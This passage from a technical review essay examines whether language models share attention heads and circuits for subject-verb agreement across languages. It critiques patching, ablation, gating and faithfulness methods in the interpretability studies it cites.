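Only some of the contrasts change the verb in English, so the contrasts can be compared within one language. In all six models, the English maps were more similar to those of conjugating languages when the contrast involved "he" than when it did not. The difference was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM and smallest in Mistral and Llama-2.

This is the study's best evidence that inflection itself matters. The language, its family and the prompt's wording are the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the shift.

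The shift could still have arisen if contrasts involving "he" produced more similar maps in every language, but Gidi and colleagues' figures for conjugating languages suggest otherwise. In those languages, the minimal-pair correlation averages 0.586 both over the four conditions in which English has an ending to change and over the four in which it has none. This check is only indirect, because these figures use minimal-pair recovery while the English comparison uses target-logit recovery.

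Noise is harder to rule out. Only the contrasts with "he" change the correct English verb form, so those maps probably contain more signal. Some of the apparent shift towards conjugating languages may therefore come from better measurement. As with Swedish, a second set of prompts would show how much of it does.

### Do shared heads do the same job?

A head could matter for agreement in two languages while doing different things in each. To check, Gidi and colleagues took the 20 heads with the largest effects for each language and condition. They measured how each head divides its attention from the last position before the predicted token. The infinitive column follows by subtraction, since the three shares sum to one:

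| Top heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugating languages, minimal-pair recovery | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| Conjugating languages, target-logit recovery | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Non-conjugating languages, target-logit recovery | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

The top heads give the pronoun about 29% of their attention in conjugating languages and 18% in non-conjugating ones. This fits with the heads fetching the subject's person and number. But if the map is noisier for non-conjugating languages, more irrelevant heads would enter their top 20, which could also lower the pronoun's share.

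Next, Gidi and colleagues took the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages in a pair and compared each head's three shares in one language with its shares in the other. The average similarity was 0.928 for minimal-pair recovery and 0.926 for target-logit recovery. They call this "exceptionally high" and see it as evidence that the heads play the same role in both languages.

Is 0.93 actually high? Gidi and colleagues do not name the similarity measure. If it is cosine similarity, a common choice for comparing such vectors, then for two sets of shares $p$ and $q$ it equals

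$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

This measure gives 0.98 for the bottom two rows of the table. Gidi and colleagues describe the attention of these two groups as a "stark contrast", but by this measure the groups are more alike than the shared heads are. Pearson correlation would give 0.97. Both values are high because most of the attention in every row goes to "everything else", a category that includes the whole instruction apart from the verb.

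Averages over many heads differ less than individual heads do, so 0.98 is not the right baseline for 0.93. But two individual heads can also have a high cosine similarity when they function differently. For example, a head with attention shares of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68 gives the pronoun six times as much attention as one with shares of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, yet their cosine similarity is 0.94.

The similarity of 0.93 needs a baseline from unrelated heads, such as a top head in Spanish compared with a different top head in Italian. It would be impressive if these mismatched pairs averaged 0.60, but would mean little if they averaged 0.90. A second baseline would take heads that have no effect on agreement and compare each one with itself across languages. Because the prompts share a layout, heads that always attend to the first token or to a neighbouring position would look similar in any two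 languages.

### What the prompt leaves out

In Gidi and colleagues' template, the verb comes directly after the pronoun. If the verb form is a single token, such as "como", the model predicts it at the pronoun's position, where the person of the subject is already available, so no head has to move that information from another position. If the form is split into two tokens, such as "met" and "o", the pronoun is one token before the position where the model predicts the ending. The experiment therefore tests only agreement between neighbouring words, for which Finlayson and colleagues found a separate pattern in GPT-2. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's sentences test agreement over a distance, so their leading head in Gemma 2B and the shared heads in Gidi and colleagues' maps may belong to different mechanisms.

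The prompt also resembles a line from a grammar book, so some shared heads may help with conjugation tables in any language but do little in ordinary sentences. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalize to natural text. They chose the format because it keeps clean and corrupted prompts aligned token by token and made the models most likely to give the correct form.

Keeping only correct answers is sensible in a study of how models succeed, but it may remove the cases in which languages differ most. If a model has one mechanism that works well in Spanish and a poorer one for some Hindi verbs, the filter removes many of the Hindi prompts that use the poorer one. The filters also excluded Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh. Irish and Welsh normally put the verb before the subject, which the template does not allow. The 24 conjugating languages left are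 all Indo-European except Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish.

Gidi and colleagues checked several other explanations. In a smaller set of languages, neither a model's size nor its accuracy in a language consistently predicted how similar the maps were. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made no consistent difference. Across saved versions of a BLOOM model, the similarity between languages tended to rise during training. This suggests the model learns to share heads, although maps from early in training may also be noisier because the model conjugates less confidently.

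### When only one language marks the distinction

Zhang and colleagues studied a rule that English has and Chinese lacks. English marks the past tense on the verb, as in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked," while the Chinese version uses the same verb form in both sentences. They compared the heads that Qwen2-0.5B, a small model trained heavily on both languages, uses for each language.

English and Chinese shared most of the circuit. Head 3 in layer 21, for example, copies the verb from the first sentence and was active about equally often in both languages. Head 4 in layer 19, which promotes past-tense forms, was frequently active only in English. The feed-forward parts also added the ending in English but not in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses a common circuit and adds language-specific components where a language needs them.

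The past-tense head may be the best candidate so far for a head with a grammatical role in only one language. But English was compared only with Chinese, so the model could use this head for any language that marks tense on the verb. Testing German or French would show whether the head is specific to English or handles past tense across languages. The third person singular results suggest that it works across languages, since the same heads that matter in conjugating languages seem to become important in English when its grammar requires conjugation.

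The evidence for this task is also thinner than for name completion. Zhang and colleagues used 62 verbs, and the correct verb was Qwen's top prediction for 58% of them in English and 26% (16 verbs) in Chinese. Some of the difference between the languages might be because the model does the Chinese task less well.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two separately trained models of the same size, GPT-2 small trained on English and another model trained on Chinese. Both had developed similar circuits for name completion, so similar solutions can appear without training on several languages. In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, mostly the same individual heads served both languages, although a multilingual model could in principle contain a separate copy of the circuit for each.

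### Shared features and shared heads

Heads can also differ between languages while the information they deliver is the same. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for this information directly in the running state of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite the running state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

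$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum misses. Features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as number, gender and tense, from the middle layer in each of 23 languages, then took the 32 features that influenced each classifier most. For the same property, two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features, an overlap of 50% when shared features are divided by all the features in either set. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it.

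Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features and retested the classifiers. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered Llama's average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

These ablations show what the classifiers depend on, which may not be what the model uses when it writes. Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on the model's output, so they also changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature often turned a present-tense translation into the past tense or a singular into a plural, usually without affecting other grammatical properties. For some properties, changing one feature was often not enough, and how strong the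 change needed to be varied with the property and the language.

The autoencoder may be biased towards shared features, because its training text was mostly English. A direction active only in Hindi would have appeared rarely in that text, so the autoencoder might not have learned it. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoder also reconstructs other languages well, which partly addresses this concern.

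Languages can share a plural feature without sharing the heads that write it. One head could write the feature in German and another in Hindi, and later layers would read it the same way. The running state is a sum of component outputs, so we can't tell from it which head contributed what. Ferrando and Costa-jussà could show that languages share both the head and the signal in Gemma 2B only because they examined that head's output.

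The degree of sharing also seems to vary. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the 1% of units (numbers in the running state) whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In English, ablating these units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average across seven models, compared with 1.7 for random units. In Gemma-3-4B, the units for agreement in Russian and English overlapped by 10.0%, and those for Chinese and English by 2.2%. Two random sets would overlap by 1%. Within English, the units for different types of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%.

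Across 57 languages, the overlap between the units used for subject-verb agreement rose with the similarity of the languages' syntax. Among the 90 languages Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared, it ranged from zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. This fits Gidi and colleagues' finding that shared grammar is associated with shared components. But languages with similar syntax are often related and share vocabulary, and a model may process similar words with the same units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested something close to this in English by replacing nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency while keeping the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, more than the Russian and English agreement units overlapped with each other.

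## What can these methods prove about a circuit shared across languages?

Suppose every measurement so far were exact, free of gradient errors and self-repair, with plenty of random controls. What could researchers then conclude? "This head matters for agreement in German and in French" is a much weaker claim than "German and French share a circuit for agreement", and the two need different experiments. This table runs roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest:

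| Claim | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|
| The head influences the output | Change the head's output in any way and see whether the prediction changes |
| The model needs the head | Ablate the head and compare the harm with that from matched random heads |
| The head is enough to restore the answer | Copy its output from a correct run into a corrupted one |
| The same head matters in two languages | Repeat the ablation or the copying in both |
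| The head does the same work in both | Put its output from one language into the other and check for the predicted effect |
| The languages share the whole circuit | Find the circuit in one language, disable everything else, and test the other language on it |

Brinton and colleagues test whether heads are necessary by ablating them, and their results across 56 directions show that many of the same heads matter regardless of the languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used an English number signal to change Spanish verbs, which supports a claim about what a head does. The shared feature space that Brinton and colleagues propose is closer to the bottom of the table, and they say their experiments do not rule out other mechanisms.

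In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the experiments behind them. Readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the method can establish, as when a paper finds a circuit and calls it "the" circuit. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

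### Needed, or enough?

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of a patch determines which of these two claims it tests. If the clean prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key to the cabinet", copying a head's clean output into the corrupted run tests whether that output is enough to bring back "are". Copying the corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean output to keep predicting "are". Mean ablation also tests whether the model needs the clean output, because it changes the head's output in a clean run and shows what breaks.

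The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose the model predicts the right verb only if heads A and B both work, or alternatively that either head will do:

| How the heads combine | Clean output of A into the corrupted run | Corrupted output of A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both must work | No effect, because B is still wrong | The answer breaks |
| Either will do | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still right |

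Gidi and colleagues copied clean outputs into corrupted runs, so their maps show which heads help restore a verb ending. Brinton and colleagues apparently scored heads by how much performance dropped after switching to the wrong source sentence, which tests whether a head is necessary. Two heads that back each other up could therefore stand out in the first study and go undetected in the second, even if both studies had used the same task.

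"Enough" also has a narrow meaning here, because the rest of the model is still running. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer because its clean value already contains the results of earlier steps, but restoring the head alone does nothing while "Peace" is missing from the prompt. Similarly, a late head that restores a German verb ending may only pass on what earlier components computed.

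The choice of prompts also limits the claim. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt finds the parts that respond to the language, because the fact stays the same. A search for heads that control language identity should use the second kind of pair, but the translation scores of Brinton and colleagues come from the first kind.

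Joshi and colleagues point out that an average ablation effect over many prompts does not show that the model needed the component on any particular prompt. Ablating POS-10 lowered Llama's grammaticality margin by 0.092 on average. This average could reflect a tiny loss on every sentence or a loss of 9.2 on one sentence in a hundred, which would eliminate a typical margin. Researchers can run the same sentence with and without the heads, so they could easily publish the full distribution of effects.

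### One head with several jobs

A head that matters in two languages may still do different things in each. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool for examining what a head does across a broad sample of text, and apply it to heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. They conclude that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Earlier work had described one of these heads as measuring the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it does three unrelated things:

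- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which is the behaviour already known.
- In a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", it attends from the second piece to the first.
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" back to "interpret".

The head's activations fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident in this reading, though they have not yet split the head into three parts and shown that together they reproduce the original head.

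A head that joins the pieces of split words could easily pass for language-specific. Tokenizers cut words into more pieces in some languages than in others, so ablating this head might do more harm in Turkish than in English, even though the head has no connection with Turkish grammar. Researchers could detect this mistake by comparing the effect on Turkish words that stay whole with the effect on words that split, but not by using a matched random control.

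Studying a head on a narrow task can also make its role look narrower than it is. Researchers had identified another head in the same model as one that picks the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most strongly contain such questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it generally finds and copies whatever the model is about to output, but they say they can't yet describe this role precisely enough to test it. Such a role might explain why the POS-10 translation heads also matter for exam questions.

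Attention patterns alone can't show what a head does, because a word's position may hold information from elsewhere in the text. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Gidi and colleagues compared how much attention shared heads give to the pronoun in different languages. That amount could be the same in two languages even if the head reads different information at the pronoun in each.

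### What a list of heads leaves out

A circuit includes connections as well as components. Two languages could use the same head to carry the subject's grammatical number, but a feed-forward layer might use that head's output in one language and another head might use it in the other. The languages would then share the first head but have different circuits.

Feed-forward layers are also missing from the list, although they appear to be essential. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked in five models for the circuits behind ten main tasks, all in English. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, and most of the connections shared by all the circuits ran between these layers. The circuit for subject-verb agreement needed only 0.71% of a model's connections on average. Measured in whole components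 instead of connections, circuits took up about a quarter of the model, far more than the ten heads in POS-10.

Brinton and colleagues measured their translation scores only at the colon before the translation, so a circuit built from those scores would leave out the processing at earlier tokens.

### Can there be "the circuit for German"?

The phrase assumes that one set of heads does the work. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested this assumption for several tasks, though not for separate languages. Like Liu and colleagues, they attach a gate to each head, here written $G_{\ell,h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$. They adjust only these gates, between 0 and 1, to minimize

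$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term rewards gates that make the correct text $y$ likely after the prompt $x$. The second term gently pushes every gate towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if $\lambda$ is negative. Here $\sigma^{-1}$ is a clipped function that increases with the gate.

Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point they fit them twice more, once with a push towards 1, which gives $G^+$, and once with a push towards 0, which gives $G^-$. A head that makes no difference to the task simply follows the push. This yields three classes:

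| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected result of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ | No change |

Ablating heads in order of these scores changed the probability of the correct text as expected.

They repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds, and the classes changed a great deal. The table shows the share of heads in Llama-3.1-8B with a score of at least 0.5:

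| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating at least once | Interfering at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 21.2% |

For syntax, only about 14 of the 1,024 heads were facilitating in every run, while about 700 were facilitating in at least one. The last two figures in the syntax row add up to more than 100%, so at least a quarter of the heads must have been classed as helpful in one run and harmful in another. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several sets of heads, that each set is sufficient on its own and overlaps little with the others, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

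The sets are not arbitrary. Across the four models tested, about a quarter of heads were facilitating for syntax. If each run had picked a quarter at random, about 95% of heads would have appeared at least once and almost none in all ten runs. In the actual runs, the sets seem to share a small stable core, with interchangeable heads around it. Closing a gate is a form of zero ablation, which may distort some of the classes. Because the gates cover only heads, each set is sufficient only with every feed-forward layer in place.

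Comparing languages by their lists of heads is risky when more than one set of heads is sufficient for a behavior. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism that works by majority vote, in which any majority is enough to determine the result. Suppose five identical heads vote on the verb form, and German and French both use all five. A search for a smallest sufficient set returns three heads, and there are ten possible sets of three. If the German and French searches each returned one of the ten at random, they would disagree nine times out of ten, even though both languages use the same five heads.

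Researchers should therefore describe "the circuit for German" as something like "a set of heads that is enough for this German test, with the rest of the model in place". Before interpreting a difference between the German and French sets, they should repeat the search several times in German alone. If two German sets overlap no more than a German and a French set do, the difference between the German and French sets is not evidence of an effect of language.

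Gating can also be used to check patching. On simple word tasks, such as producing a word's opposite, the heads that patching identified scored higher for facilitation than other heads, based on each head's best score over ten runs. Nam and colleagues think patching is reliable about the heads it finds but probably misses others. If patching finds no German head, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

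### Testing the whole circuit

A faithfulness test keeps a proposed circuit intact and disables everything else. Hanna and colleagues run the model on a clean prompt and replace the signal on every connection outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted prompt. If $m$ is the full model's score, $m_\emptyset$ its score on the corrupted prompt and $m_C$ the score with only the circuit intact, then

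$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

With invented scores of 0.8 for the full model, −0.8 for the corrupted prompt and 0.56 for the circuit, faithfulness is $1.36/1.6 = 0.85$. Hanna and colleagues add connections in order of estimated effect until the circuit reaches this level. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the correct answer.

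High faithfulness is only one requirement. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. They tested six circuits from the literature and found that the ones hard-coded into a model fitted the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. So a published circuit for a single English task may fall short of these criteria even before anyone compares it with a circuit for another language.

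Random circuits serve as a control for such tests, much as random heads do for ablation. Shi and colleagues, among others, build them by drawing connections uniformly at random. This control is easy to beat, because randomly chosen connections seldom form a complete route from the input to the output. It also makes nearly any overlap between two circuits look significant, because two random circuits that each contain 1% of a model's connections should share only about 0.5% of their combined connections.

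The median overlap between the task circuits of Hanna and colleagues was 11%, far above that level but still small. They wanted to know whether tasks about linguistic form, such as agreement and the choice between "ever" and "never", share a mechanism that tasks about reasoning or facts do not use. The median was 15% between two tasks about form and 11% between a task about form and one about reasoning or facts. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are nearly the same task, overlapped by only 43%. By this standard, a German and a French agreement circuit with an overlap of 40% would be quite similar.

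They also ran each circuit on the other tasks to test whether it could perform them. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two tasks about form. Between a task about form and one of the other kind, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task's circuit they ran. These values are all low, but clustering the tasks by them separated the tasks about form from the others, which an analysis of overlap had not done. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components.

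The same test would work well for languages. Researchers could find the agreement circuit in German, disable the rest of the model and measure the French margin. A faithfulness near 0.85 would be strong evidence of a shared circuit. A low value would be harder to interpret, because the search in German might keep only three of the five voting heads from the earlier example and leave out connections that French needs. Testing a second, independently found German circuit on German would show how much faithfulness to expect when the language stays the same.

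Path patching tests the connections themselves. A path is one route from the input through particular components to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the real text along the paths that a hypothesis calls important and a different text along all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the prediction should not change. They measure success by

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{hypothesis}}}{E_{\text{none}}}$$

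where $E$ is the average change in the model's loss, and $E_{\text{none}}$ is its value when no path through the heads under study counts as important.

They applied this to two "induction heads" in a small model with two layers. After "Newport Folk" has appeared once, such heads help to predict "Folk" after the next "Newport". In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head then looks for a word marked "Newport". They tested the simplest version of this explanation and then extended it in stages:

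| Paths included | Share explained |
|---|---|
| The simple explanation | 28.2% |
| Also information about the same tokens that passes through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also matches with up to three preceding tokens | 55.2% |
| Also a separate tendency to repeat certain words | 73.5% |

The last step was necessary because one of the two heads also tends to repeat words that often recur, regardless of what came before them. The two induction heads were the same at every stage, so a list of them would have been correct from the start, even though the simplest account of how they work explained little more than a quarter of their effect.

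Path patching could also clarify the NEG-10 result. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it can distinguish a component that acts through a later component from one that has a direct effect, which a later component boosts or cancels. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. The NEG-10 heads might lower the score of the correct verb form directly, or they might weaken a signal from other heads.

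### Is a partial account good enough?

Defenders of localization can reply that a partial account need only predict what an intervention will do. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and others, who proposed in 2025 that researchers judge interpretability by how well it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hope that even very incomplete accounts will be useful, for example in finding inputs that make a model fail.

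These methods have had successes. Lasnier and colleagues made Gemma mix languages by zeroing 1% of its heads, without knowing the rest of the circuit. Nam and colleagues went further and predicted an effect on a task they had not used. They took six word tasks, including English-to-French translation and forming plurals, and presented each in two versions, one with examples and one with a written instruction. They fitted gates that disabled the example version of five tasks while preserving the instruction version. The same gates reduced accuracy on the example version of the sixth task to zero.

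It was harder to predict what the gates would preserve. With plurals as the sixth task, the gates were supposed to preserve accuracy with instructions, but it fell from 98% to 21%. In the opposite direction, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92% from the same starting point. On English-to-French translation, the accuracy that was supposed to be preserved held up in both directions. The same procedure could disable German and preserve French on several grammatical rules, then test both languages on a new rule. If German failed and French survived on the new rule, that would be much better evidence of German-specific heads than any ranking of heads.

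Brinton and colleagues predicted that if translation relies on shared representations, a model should translate Xhosa better after training on more Xhosa text, even without translations. Training on text that was 80% Xhosa raised Llama's BLEU score from Xhosa into English from 16.84 to 24.81, compared with 24.88 after training on sentences paired with their translations. In a smaller model, TinyAya-3B, training without translations gave 73% of the gain from paired sentences. These results fit the prediction, but they don't show that languages share heads, because heads that process only Xhosa could produce the same gain.

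Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of prompts supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. This objection matters less to a developer who wants Vietnamese summaries in Vietnamese, because the developer can test the intervention on those summaries without a theory of the circuit. But success on one set of prompts isn't enough for a linguist to conclude that two languages share a grammatical mechanism.

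Most of this evidence comes from small models. Brinton and colleagues used two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, and Nam and colleagues used models with 1 to 8 billion. Hanna and colleagues stopped at 8 billion because their circuit-finding methods needed too much memory and computation to run on larger models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 1.5 billion with GPT-2 XL, and noted in 2023 that leading models were already orders of magnitude larger. A larger model has more heads that it could divide among languages or use as backups, and tests on 8-billion-parameter models can't show how it uses them.
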